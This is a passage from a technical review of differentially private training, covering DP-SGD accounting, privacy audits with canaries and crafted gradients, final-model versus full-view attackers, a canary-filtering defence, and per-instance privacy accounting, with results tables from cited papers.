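The correction term causes a separate problem because it depends on multipliers, one per auxiliary model, that accumulate past updates without noise and carry over from step to step. The proof counts privacy loss for a record only at steps whose batch contains it. But the record can also influence later steps through the multipliers, so even an accounting for a full-view attacker would have to count privacy loss at more steps than the proof does.

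DP-DT also requires many auxiliary models, 40 in the image experiments and 16 in the language experiment. Chen and colleagues describe storing that many full copies of a large language model as prohibitive, and for the language task they trained only small add-on matrices inside the network. A repaired proof would have to show that the influence of old records fades under noisy gradient steps on a network's own non-convex loss, a question Annamalai's counterexample left open.

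## What attacks recover with and without the intermediate models

No one has proved whether the final model of an ordinary network leaks less than the standard ε allows, but privacy audits can provide evidence. An audit attacks a training method and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on the true ε. If this bound is close to the accounted ε, the accounting is nearly exact for the kind of attacker in the audit. If it is far below, either training leaks less than the accounting allows or the attack was too weak.

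### From error rates to a lower bound

The auditor chooses a dataset and a canary, then trains many models, half of them with the canary and half without. The attack gives each model a score, often the model's error on the canary, and guesses that the canary was present if the error is below a threshold. Counting the wrong guesses gives a false positive rate FP and a false negative rate FN. Differential privacy limits how small these can be together, and rearranging the two inequalities for attackers' error rates gives

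ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN).

The auditor keeps the larger bound. Suppose an attack is tested on 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. It wrongly flags 10 of the models without the canary (5%) and misses 80 of the models with it (40%). If these were the attack's true error rates, ε would be at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. But the true rates may be higher, so the auditor replaces each observed rate with the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, here 9% and 47%, which lowers the bound to about 1.8.

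The number of models limits the ε that an audit can certify. With 200 models of each kind, an audit can certify only about ε = 4.0, even if the attack makes no mistakes. Certifying ε = 10 would take roughly 81,000 models of each kind.

Auditors of neural networks therefore usually assume that the attacker's error curve is the one for telling apart two Gaussians of equal variance whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. One pair of error rates then determines μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ determines ε at any δ. In the example, the rates of 9% and 47% give an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, instead of 1.8. The estimate is higher because the Gaussian shape implies rare, highly revealing outcomes that the 400 models were too few to show.

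Many auditors also choose the threshold and measure the error rates on the same models, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. Modi and colleagues warn that neither this practice nor assuming a Gaussian error curve is valid in general. The Gaussian curve can be wrong when training samples its batches at random or when the attacker sees only the final model. In their counterexample, the first step draws a random number, and the second uses the record only if that number is positive. If the record is in the dataset, the final output is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, and no value of μ reproduces its error curve. Most of the final-model audits below use both practices, so their results are estimates rather than certified lower bounds.

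### What the attacker sees and what the auditor plants

Audits differ in whether the attacker sees the intermediate models and in what the auditor can plant. Some plant a real input, such as a mislabelled image, which the training code processes like any other record. Others plant a crafted gradient, which the auditor adds directly to the batch's gradient sum at the maximum length, C, without finding a record that would produce it.

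The standard proof also covers crafted gradients. A trainer who computes all gradients in-house can stop anyone from inserting one directly, but some real record might still produce the same gradients. A guarantee can therefore exclude them only with a proof that no record produces them.

### Full-view attacks match the accounting

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) were the first to reach the accounted ε of DP-SGD with an actual attack. Their strongest attacker saw every intermediate model and also controlled the dataset, the order of the batches and the training settings. Attacks under more realistic restrictions recovered a much smaller ε, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that differential privacy is conservative for many real deployments.

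*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) matched the accounting on ordinary datasets, using crafted gradients and a full-view attacker, so the earlier match did not depend on the contrived dataset. Better accounting therefore cannot lower the ε of DP-SGD against a full-view attacker. The audit needed only two training runs instead of thousands, because it measured the leakage of individual steps and added it up with a composition theorem.

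Two training runs are still too many for a very large model. A single-run audit includes or omits each of many canaries by coin toss, then guesses which were included. Because all the guesses concern one model, their errors are not independent and the usual confidence intervals do not apply. The method Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced in 2023 handles this dependence but gives loose bounds, even for a single addition of Gaussian noise whose exact ε is known.

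*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the bounds can be tight despite the dependence. Single-run attacks usually report only their most confident guesses, and earlier analyses ignored how this selection affects accuracy. The paper modelled the selection explicitly and obtained tight results for several private algorithms, including Gaussian noise with random sampling, the basic step of DP-SGD.

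Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, replace yes-or-no guesses with fitted Gaussians. They give each canary its own direction, add up the noisy gradients along that direction over all steps, and fit one Gaussian to the totals for included canaries and another to the rest. The Gaussian assumption is safer here than in most audits because each total includes independent noise from 2,500 steps, and they estimate that the approximation error is far below δ. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accounted ε of 8 and 5,000 canaries, they recovered an ε of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the 2023 method and 4.7 for a 2025 refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

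A tighter audit is also better at finding faulty code. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a program with a stated ε of 8: noise scaled to half the real clipping threshold, twice the stated number of steps, and twice the stated sampling rate. The errors raised the true ε to between 12 and 22. Their audit returned values from 9.8 to 16.2, so it detected every error, while the 2023 method detected none.

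Their attacker is allowed to see every intermediate model, but the score barely depends on them. In plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate, the sum of the noisy gradients along one coordinate equals the total change in that weight, up to a constant factor. Anyone who knows the starting weights can calculate that change from the final model. Most of the 6.7 therefore seems to come from the crafted gradients rather than from access to the intermediate models.

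### Crafted gradients when only the final model is visible

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested this directly in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Before training, their attacker picks one weight of the network and crafts a gradient of length C that affects only that weight. After training, the attacker measures how far the weight has moved. The attacker also knows which records enter each batch, which removes the protection from random sampling and isolates the effect of hiding the intermediate models.

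When the attacker inserted the crafted gradient in all 250 steps, the audited ε matched the accounted ε for two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10. A large network spreads ordinary gradients over so many weights that each receives very little, so a crafted gradient on one randomly chosen weight stands out. Choosing the weight at random worked less well in a network with only 68 weights, but the audited ε came close to the accounted ε again when the attacker first simulated the training and picked the weight that changed least.

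Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models does not improve the privacy guarantee for a record used at every step. The same was true in the one-dimensional example with a constant slope.

DP-SGD normally uses a given record at only some steps. Cebere and colleagues therefore also tested inserting the gradient at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, and lengthened training to keep the accounted ε the same. The attack then recovered less than the accounted ε, and the gap was larger at the longer interval, because noise added between insertions made the gradient's effect harder to detect. The standard accounting does not count this noise as extra protection. In principle, the planted gradient could alter how the other records change the model at later steps, and those changes would preserve evidence of it.

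To see how strong that effect can be, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss as well. The model is a single weight, and the crafted gradient enters only at the first step. After that, the rest of the batch pushes the weight at full strength, in one direction if it is above a threshold and in the other if it is below. The threshold is halfway between the weight's expected values with and without the canary, so later steps preserve the difference.

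The outcome depends on the batch size B relative to the noise multiplier σ. In each update, the batch can move the weight by up to C, while the noise has standard deviation σC/B.

- If B is large relative to σ, the noise rarely overrides the batch. The audited ε after 25 steps equals the ε after one, so concealment does not help.
- If B is small relative to σ, the noise erases part of the trace. The audited ε falls at first but then levels off above zero, whereas on a loss with a constant slope it would keep falling towards zero.

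Annamalai's loss function, which stores the whole run in the weights, leads to the same conclusion for large batches. In practice, private training uses batches that are very large relative to the noise, and VaultGemma is an extreme case. A theorem that covers every loss function therefore could not lower VaultGemma's ε appreciably by assuming that the intermediate models are hidden.

VaultGemma does not necessarily leak as much as the constructed example, where one early gradient determines the gradients of every other record in the batch from then on. Other researchers have built networks whose starting weights make one chosen input produce nearly the same single-weight gradient throughout training, so a real record can sometimes imitate the simpler attack. Cebere and colleagues think such a record probably could not also steer the gradients of all the others.

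### An estimate from linear losses

The strongest final-model attacks use a canary whose gradient stays the same throughout training and does not affect other records. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a formula in *The Last Iterate Advantage*. If every record's loss is linear in the weights, all gradients are constant and the final model is a sum of gradients and noise. Only the canary's direction matters, and the other records contribute the same amount whether or not the canary is present.

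With C = 1, let training run for T steps and let each record enter a batch with probability q. The attacker then has to distinguish two distributions:

- with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)
- without the canary: N(0, σ²T)

The binomial term counts how often training used the canary, and the Gaussian term is the accumulated noise. For linear losses, the ε that separates these distributions is a proven, exact guarantee for the final model. For a neural network it is only an estimate, but computing it takes almost no time and doesn't require training a model.

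Steinke and colleagues compared the estimate with the standard accounting and with final-model audits that used real inputs. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on PersonaChat, a set of conversations, and trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of images.

| Task | Batch size | Standard ε | Linear-loss estimate | Audited ε | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.3 |
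| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | perplexity 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | accuracy 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | accuracy 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | accuracy 78.2% |

(Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.)

The standard ε rises steeply as batches shrink, while the estimate barely changes. A smaller batch needs less noise in its sum to keep the noise in the average update the same. A full-view attacker therefore faces less noise at each step that used the canary. A final-model attacker sees only the total, in which the noise of all T steps obscures the canary's few contributions. The canary contributes Tq to the total on average and the noise has standard deviation σ√T, so this attacker's success depends roughly on q√T/σ, which stays the same if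 q and σ fall in proportion.

Steinke and colleagues suggest that large batches may be unnecessary for privacy, and trainers could use much smaller ones if the estimate were a guarantee. But in the table, cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 512 weakens the proven guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 26 without improving the model, though each training step would take less compute. At the large batch sizes that careful trainers already use, concealing the intermediate models lowers the estimate only from 8 to about 6.

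The remaining gap, from about 6 to about 2, has a different cause, because both figures assume an attacker who sees only the final model. Steinke and colleagues planted a constant gradient (the canary) among records whose own gradients were all zero, and ran the simulation 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without. The audited ε came close to the estimate except in very short runs. The same kind of crafted gradient did much worse among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where even mislabelled images did better. Cebere and colleagues found the reverse, although their attacker knew the batches and subtracted the starting weights. Agrawal and colleagues found that ordinary gradients added nothing measurable along their canaries' directions. Steinke and colleagues' poor result may therefore be due more to their choice of test than to any protection from the other images.

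The canaries for Gemma 2 were tokens that never occur in PersonaChat, and Steinke and colleagues left the search for better canaries to later work. An audited value of 2.0, compared with a standard ε of 26, is therefore weak evidence that the true leakage is close to 2.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Steinke and colleagues also constructed cases in which the final model leaks more than their estimate. In the mildest case, a regulariser (a penalty on the weights that does not depend on the data and that training does not clip) resets the weights at every step, so the final model reflects only the last step. Adding steps can lower the linear estimate because the noise grows along with the signal, so the estimate for T steps can be smaller than the true ε of that last step. Taking the largest estimate over all shorter runs corrects the underestimate in this case.

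A regulariser that halves the weights at each step can still give a larger ε than the repaired estimate. With three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the linear loss gives ε = 2.222 and a full reset gives 2.182, but halving gives 2.274. Over a wide range of settings, the excess was at most 3%, so the estimate is a good approximation for this family of losses.

Two further constructions remove all the protection from hiding the intermediate models. In one, an artificial regulariser moves the contents of each coordinate to the next at every step and multiplies them by a large number. New noise is then too small to obscure old observations, so the whole run can be read from the final model. The other stores the history in the weights without a regulariser, using a specially designed nonlinear model and malicious training records, and the audited ε reaches the full standard value.

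Steinke and colleagues consider these examples too contrived to occur in practice, and none of their attacks on realistic training exceeded the estimate. The estimate is therefore useful for predicting what current audits will find. It can't replace the standard ε as a privacy guarantee for the people in the data, because nobody has described a class of real networks and datasets for which it is an upper bound.

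### Real inputs and the choice of starting weights

Before 2024, audits that used real inputs and only the final model recovered an ε of at most about 2 on the MNIST handwritten digits and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, when the accounted ε was 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, raised these values considerably by changing the initial weights. The standard guarantee holds for any initial weights, so an auditor may choose the worst ones.

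They first trained a network without privacy on separate data from the same source. This network already handles ordinary images well, so their gradients are small when private training begins, and the canary's gradient stands out. At an accounted ε of 10, the results were:

| Private training | Audited ε, ordinary start | Audited ε, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole network | 3.41 | 6.48 |
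| CIFAR-10, whole network | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer of a pre-trained network | 7.69 | 8.30 |

The largest change is on CIFAR-10, where worst-case starting weights raised the result from 0.69 to 4.96 with the same type of network, accounted ε and final-model attacker. An auditor who had tried only ordinary starting weights could have concluded that training was about seven times as private as the later attack showed. With 1,000 training records, the worst-case start gave 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, because less noise hides the canary when there are fewer records.

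The last row matters most in practice because fine-tuning only the last layer of a publicly pre-trained network is a common way to get useful accuracy with privacy. Even from an ordinary initialization, the audit measures an ε of almost 8, against the accounted 10. The convex final-model theorems can apply here, but the audit gives no sign that they improve much on the standard accounting.

Two features of the experiments favour the attacker. First, every step used the whole dataset and therefore included the canary, as in the case where Cebere and colleagues found no benefit from hiding the intermediate models. Second, the results for whole networks come from only 100 models with the canary and 100 without. With so few models, even a perfect attack would certify an ε of only about 3.3 by the direct formula, so the values of 6.48 and 4.96 depend on the Gaussian shortcut. That shortcut has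 better support here than in most final-model audits because the batches were not sampled, but hiding the intermediate models can still change the shape of the error curve.

### Filtering out the records that audits use

The canaries in these audits are unusual images that are blank, mislabelled, or altered to confuse the network. Modi and colleagues (August 2026) ask whether a trainer could remove such records. After each pass through the data, their method scores every record by the largest component of its gradient and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over a full run, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

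This filter keeps the proven ε of DP-SGD, even though removing data during training could reveal information. A record's score depends only on the record and the current private model. If two datasets differ in one record, removing the k highest-scoring records from each leaves datasets that still differ in at most one record, so the usual composition argument applies to the next step.

They trained 400 models for each audit at an accounted ε of 10, and the attacker saw only the final model:

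| Canary | MNIST, unfiltered | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the network | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all six comparisons, but on a dataset of shopping records at the same ε, it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The filter also removes rare groups of legitimate records. In a test with coloured digits, where 0.5% of the images in each class had the less common colour, it removed all the images in that colour.

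These values use both statistical shortcuts and shrink sharply without them. For a blank canary on unfiltered MNIST, the audited ε is 3.71 with both shortcuts. It falls to 1.58 when the auditor reserves half of the models for choosing the threshold, and to 0.18 when the auditor also drops the Gaussian assumption. This last method is formally valid, but it returns 0 for the same canary and a small network on CIFAR-10 even without the filter, so it cannot show that filtering made any difference there. On MNIST, a larger audit with 1,000 models gives 0.89 without the filter and 0 with it, so the improvement for that canary does not depend on the shortcuts.

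Crafted gradients get past the filter. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 copies of one gradient just small enough to escape removal, and the audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter, which is the value a perfect attack on 400 models gives under the Gaussian shortcut. This doesn't contradict the accounted ε of 10, because that bound applies to one record, not a group of 500.

In another test, the filter increased the leakage. Modi and colleagues planted 500 large gradients and 600 slightly smaller ones that pointed the opposite way, so the two sets cancelled out. The audited ε for the whole group was 4.43. When the filter removed the larger gradients, nothing cancelled the smaller ones, and the audited ε rose to 27.26.

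Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this with real inputs, because they could not control the size of an input's gradient throughout training. They tried to optimise a single canary to evade the filter, but the filter caught it within about 17 of the 100 passes on average. By then the canary had become easier to hide and less useful for the audit. Groups of real inputs did better, and the audited ε for a group of 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

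The zeros in the table show that the filter removes auditors' current canaries before the model learns much from them. They provide little evidence about a record that passes the filter as ordinary but still leaves a trace in the model, and the proven ε for such a record remains 10.

### How much a failed attack can show

An audit can prove that training leaks at least a certain amount, but not that it leaks no more. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that are meant to protect privacy but have no proof that they do, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

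Earlier evaluations were misleading partly because they averaged attack success over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing else. That person has no privacy, but across all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass the evaluation. The earlier evaluations also used attacks that were outdated or ignored how the defence worked, and compared the defences with badly tuned versions of DP-SGD.

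The audits of DP-SGD avoid the averaging problem because they measure success on a canary chosen to be vulnerable. Weak attacks can still distort their results, as the jump from 0.69 to 4.96 with better starting weights shows. The audited values near 2 in Steinke and colleagues' table and the zeros after filtering may also reflect weak attacks.

Modi and colleagues present an audited ε as a measure of vulnerability to the best attacks now known, and accept that it is not a security guarantee. Stronger attacks can only raise it, and they keep the proven ε alongside it. If the audits are too weak, a trainer who used the filter still has the original guarantee, which users of the five defences never had. Modi and colleagues also say that their audit results of zero could mean either that the filtered method really leaks less or that auditors need better tests.

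They did try one attack that Aerni and colleagues had used to break an earlier defence. That defence disguises how confident the model is, so the attack uses only the predicted labels for shifted and mirrored copies of an image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 28.5% of the canaries under the earlier defence and 0.95% under the filter, in training without privacy noise. The 0.95% is still more than nine times what guessing would achieve.

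Aerni and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a large ε can overstate practical leakage. They tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with so little noise that its proven guarantee was meaningless. DP-SGD still protected the most vulnerable records against their strengthened attacks better than all five other defences did at similar accuracy.

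## Guarantees for one record in one dataset

Audits of DP-SGD often recover little about ordinary records, but a low result could always be due to a weak attack. A proof could rule out that explanation for a given record if it only had to cover that record in one dataset. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) introduced the definition that such proofs use.

### Fixing the dataset and the record

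For a dataset D and a record x, D + x denotes the dataset with the record added. A training algorithm A has (ε, δ)-per-instance privacy for the pair (D, x) if the DP inequality holds between A(D) and A(D + x), in both directions and for every set of possible outputs. The inequality does not have to hold for any other pair. For a fixed δ, ε(D, x) is the smallest ε that satisfies the definition for that pair, and the standard DP ε is the supremum of ε(D, x) over all datasets and records. The attacker is assumed to know as much as in standard DP.

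Wang illustrates the difference with a township that publishes its average household income with some noise. If the noise is small enough for the figure to be useful, the figure would reveal whether the richest person in the world lived there. The standard DP guarantee has to cover that person, so the release has a very large ε, even if every actual resident has an ordinary income and a small ε(D, x).

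For some simple models, ε(D, x) has a formula. Suppose a trainer fits a linear regression and adds Gaussian noise, shaped to match the spread of the data, to the coefficients. Then ε(D, x) is proportional to the model's error on x when fitted without x, times the square root of x's leverage, a standard measure of how unusual a record's inputs are. A record that the other data predict well therefore loses little privacy. In Wang's simulation, the values for people in the dataset were less than a tenth of the standard ε.

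A record's ε depends on the other records in the dataset, so it can mislead when several records are related. Wang's bound for two records is ε(D, x₁) + ε(D + x₁, x₂), where the second term is the loss for x₂ when x₁ is already in the data. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, the second term may be tiny because the model has already learned the same text from x₁, even though the loss for the pair is large. A person whose text appears twice in a dataset could therefore have a small ε for each copy but little protection overall.

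### What a small gradient costs

Consider one step of DP-SGD that uses the whole dataset and starts from known weights. Let G be the sum of the other records' clipped gradients and g the clipped gradient of x. The attacker has to tell a Gaussian centred at G + g from one centred at G, both with standard deviation σC. The Rényi divergence at order α is

α‖g‖² / (2σ²C²).

If the gradient has the maximum length C, the loss is α/(2σ²), the value that standard accounting assigns to every record. If its length is C/10, the loss is a hundredth of that.

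Over a whole run, the reduction in ε is proportionally smaller than the reduction in Rényi divergence. With σ = 20 and 100 steps, the standard total divergence is α/8, which converts to an ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A record whose gradient always had length C/10 would have a total divergence of α/800 and an ε of about 0.24. When the divergence is small, ε grows roughly with its square root, so a hundredth of the divergence gives about a tenth of the ε.

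Sampling can further reduce the privacy loss from a smaller gradient. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the loss of one step at order 2 is ln(1 + q²(e^(s²/σ²) − 1)), where s is the gradient's length as a fraction of C. At VaultGemma's noise multiplier of about 0.61, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 cuts this loss by a factor of about 500, because the exponential grows quickly with s when the noise is low.

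The sum G does not appear in the formula, so the other records affect the result only by determining which weights training reaches. A model that has learned from many images similar to x makes a small error on x, and small errors usually produce small gradients.

### Why the losses are hard to add up

The calculation for 100 steps assumed that the gradient of x had the same known length at every step. In real training, its length depends on the current weights, which depend on the noise in all earlier steps. The privacy loss at each step is therefore random.

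Standard composition theorems need a fixed bound for each step, and Wang's composition rule for per-instance privacy also assumes fixed values. To fix a value in advance, the trainer would have to use the largest gradient that x could have at any weights training might reach. Gaussian noise gives every region of weights a nonzero probability, so this maximum is often the clipping threshold again. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, point out that this is likely to cancel the benefit of measuring individual losses.

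Averaging the losses doesn't work either. Suppose the first step is a coin toss that leads to one of two models. At one, x has zero gradient and no privacy loss, and at the other, the next step gives x a Rényi loss of 4 at order 2. The average is 2, but the true loss for a full-view attacker is ln(½e⁰ + ½e⁴), or about 3.3, because Rényi divergence averages the exponentials of the losses, so the larger loss dominates. Researchers have dealt with this randomness in three ways, each of which would treat the coin toss differently.

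### Conditioning on the released models

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat the models from one completed run as fixed. The weights at each step then determine the record's gradients, and its privacy losses add up across steps. They call this output-specific privacy because the same record can have a different ε in another run. In the coin example, the reported loss would be 0 after one outcome and 4 after the other.

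The method needs little computation. An exact calculation for CIFAR-10 would need the gradient of every record at every step and about ten million numerical evaluations of the divergence, which take about seven hours. Yu and colleagues instead measure all gradients a few times per pass through the data and round their lengths to the nearest hundredth of C, which cuts the evaluation time to under three seconds. On a sample of 1,000 records, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

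| Individual ε | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

The benefit is large for easy tasks and modest for harder ones. About 35% of CIFAR-10 records reach the worst-case ε of 7.8, compared with about 3% on MNIST. The median CIFAR-10 record has an ε only about 14% below the worst case.

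The benefit also varies between groups. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. Yu and colleagues also trained a model to predict gender on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. The average ε there was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Across all the datasets, a record's ε rose with the logarithm of its final training error, with a correlation above 0.9. Membership inference attacks were also more successful against groups with a higher ε.

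A single standard ε hides these differences. A common remedy for unequal accuracy is to give groups with lower accuracy more weight in training, but this would widen the privacy gap because it makes their records more influential.

Output-specific privacy is a weaker guarantee than it appears. Its definition applies the usual inequality only to outputs that agree with the observed sequence of models. With Gaussian noise, any exact sequence has probability zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 and holds for every ε. The reported ε gets its meaning from the proof, which analyses a hypothetical run in which each step starts from the observed weights, whatever the earlier noise was. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes output-specific privacy as a guarantee that would hold if the intermediate models were not random. The per-record values are useful for comparing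 records and groups within a run, but they don't bound what an attacker could learn from the random process that produced the run.

### Dropping a record once its budget is spent

Feldman and Zrnic change the training algorithm so that the total loss cannot exceed a limit. They first prove that random losses can be added if their sum stays within a fixed budget B in every run. To do this, they track the ratio between the output's probabilities with and without x, raised to the power α. A step with Rényi loss ρ multiplies the average of this quantity by at most e^((α−1)ρ). Dividing by that factor after every step gives a quantity whose average never grows. Since the losses never add up to more than B, the average without this division is at most e^((α−1)B), so the total Rényi loss is at most B.

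An individual privacy filter enforces the condition. It keeps a running total of each record's squared gradient lengths, shrinks any gradient whose squared length would exceed the remaining budget, and drops the record once the budget is used up. In the coin example with a budget of 2, the filter would shrink the gradient at the second model to about 71% of its length, so the total could not exceed 2 in any run. In one of Feldman and Zrnic's experiments, the clipping threshold was 10 and the budget was 11,200, enough for 112 steps with gradients of length 10. A record whose gradients all had length 1 could take part in 11,200 steps.

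The result is an ordinary DP guarantee that covers every dataset and every record, even though the accounting uses individual losses. To give this guarantee, the filter has to use the worst case over all datasets that contain x, not ε(D, x) itself. Under this stricter measure, whether a record remains active depends only on its own value and the released models. If the filter used per-instance losses, the presence of x could change the other records' running totals and which of them dropped out, so information about x would continue to leak after x dropped out. For the noisy sum in DP-SGD, the two measures are equal at each step, so using the stricter one does not increase the measured loss.

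Feldman and Zrnic tested the filter on MNIST, using the whole dataset at every step. They compared well-tuned training with training whose clipping threshold was 1.5 to 2 times too high. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| ε | Tuned | Tuned, with filter | Threshold too high | Threshold too high, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29 | 93.64 | 84.47 | 92.25 |
| 0.5 | 94.62 | 94.90 | 92.07 | 94.30 |
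| 1.0 | 96.25 | 96.25 | 94.45 | 95.33 |

In well-tuned training, the filter's gains are within the variation between runs. The records with budget left are mostly ones the model already classifies correctly, so further training on them improves it little. Good tuning also tends to produce a threshold at which the difficult records use up their whole budget by the end of training. When the threshold is bad, the filter recovers much of the lost accuracy, but a well-tuned run without it still does better.

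The filter is more useful when nobody can tune the queries in advance. A platform might count how many users took part in some activity each day and use the results to choose which activity to count next. Standard accounting deducts from every user's privacy budget for every count, while the filter deducts only from the budgets of those who took part. A user can run the filter on their own device and stop responding when their budget runs out. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the filter to boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules.

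For large neural networks, the main obstacle to benefiting from individual accounting is computation. The trainer has to compute the gradient of every record at every step, including records outside the batch, which removes the computational advantage of using batches.

### Bounding the loss by an average over training runs

Thudi and colleagues leave DP-SGD unchanged and bound the true per-instance privacy loss of the whole run. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem helps little without a filter, because it requires a limit that holds in every possible run, and the gradient of x may stay at the clipping threshold throughout some very unlikely run. Thudi and colleagues' theorem gives less weight to unlikely runs.

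Let D_t be the Rényi loss of x at step t, given the model that training has reached. The total loss at order α is at most the sum over all steps of

(1/λ_t) · ln E[exp(λ_t · D_t)], with λ_t = p(α_t − 1),

where E averages over training runs and p is any number above 1. If λ_t is small, each term is close to the average of D_t, and if λ_t is large, it is close to the maximum. The Rényi order α_t equals α at the last step. For each step further back, α_t − 1 grows by a factor of p/(p − 1). This happens because the proof separates the last step from the earlier ones with Hölder's inequality, an upper bound on the average of a product, and each separation raises the order for the steps that remain.

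A small p gives less weight to the worst models but makes the order grow quickly, and the loss from Gaussian noise rises with the order. With p = 2, α_t − 1 doubles with every step back, so after 20 steps it is a million times larger and the bound is useless. A large p keeps the order nearly constant but moves each term towards the worst case. In the coin example, where the true loss is 3.3, the bound is 3.65 with p = 2 and 3.88 with p = 6.

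Thudi and colleagues set p to three times the number of steps. This raises α_t − 1 by about 40% over the whole run, so a target order of 8 becomes about 10.8 at the first step. The bound is therefore worse than the standard accounting early in training, when most gradients are still large. It can be smaller overall only if the gradients shrink enough later.

Nobody can calculate the average over training runs exactly for a neural network, so the trainer has to estimate it by repeating the training several times, recording the gradient of x in each run, and averaging the exponentials. Since the DP inequality has to hold in both directions, a full estimate requires runs with x and runs without it.

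On MNIST, Thudi and colleagues added one of 100 randomly chosen test images to the training set and trained ten models to estimate its privacy loss at each step. The average contribution per step was above the standard value at first and then fell well below it. This held for different noise levels, batch sizes and network designs. They repeated the estimate in both directions for ten training images and saw a similar decline. For some records, ε improved more than tenfold.

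The CIFAR-10 results are privacy losses for individual steps, not totals for whole runs. Many of the 500 images had losses close to the standard value, while a long tail had losses many times smaller, mostly in the second half of training. Correctly classified images had smaller losses than misclassified ones, especially towards the end. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that difficult records have the largest losses.

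Ten training runs are too few to certify these bounds. Suppose the standard accounting gives a total Rényi loss of 8 at order 8, or an ε of about 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With p at three times the number of steps, the exponent λ_t·D_t for a full-length gradient late in training is 3 × 7 × 8 = 168. If 5% of runs had a full-length gradient at some step and the rest had none, that step's contribution under the exponential average would be about 98% of the worst case. A sample of ten runs would include none of that 5% about 60% of the time.

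Thudi and colleagues argue that a constant number of runs is enough, and their estimates varied little across ten runs. But their argument limits the error only relative to the largest value the exponential average could take. An error of 10% of that value still allows a contribution of almost 99% of the worst case. The measurements make it plausible that easy records have a much smaller privacy loss than the standard ε, and they suggest why attacks on these records fail, but they don't provide a guarantee for any particular record.

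The bound covers the release of every intermediate model, so it applies to a full-view attacker. Any reduction it gives comes from the data, not from keeping checkpoints secret.

### Protection from similar records

*Gradients Look Alike* takes its title from a second way that ordinary data might protect a record. If many records push the model in the same direction, an update that includes x looks much like one that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues describe this with a sensitivity distribution, which is the distribution, over random batches, of the distance between the update with x and the update without it. It shows how often x makes a noticeable difference.

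In standard DP-SGD, the update is a sum of clipped gradients, so the distance between the updates with and without a record x, before noise is added, is always the length of x's clipped gradient. Similar records therefore give x no direct protection within a step. They help only if training on them makes x's gradient small.

The distance does vary if the trainer divides each sum by the actual number of records in the batch, as in ordinary training, instead of the expected number. Adding x then moves the update only to the extent that x's gradient differs from the batch average. For this variant, Thudi and colleagues derive a bound that compares all the batches from D with all those from D + x. On CIFAR-10, this bound was more than ten times smaller than the standard one in the middle and at the end of training. Larger batches also improved the bound because their averages resemble each other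 more closely, even though a higher sampling rate normally weakens privacy.

This variant is impractical with a standard guarantee. In the worst case, x joins a batch with only one other record, so its effect on the average is hundreds or thousands of times larger than in DP-SGD. The noise would have to increase by the same factor.

### What a per-instance bound excludes

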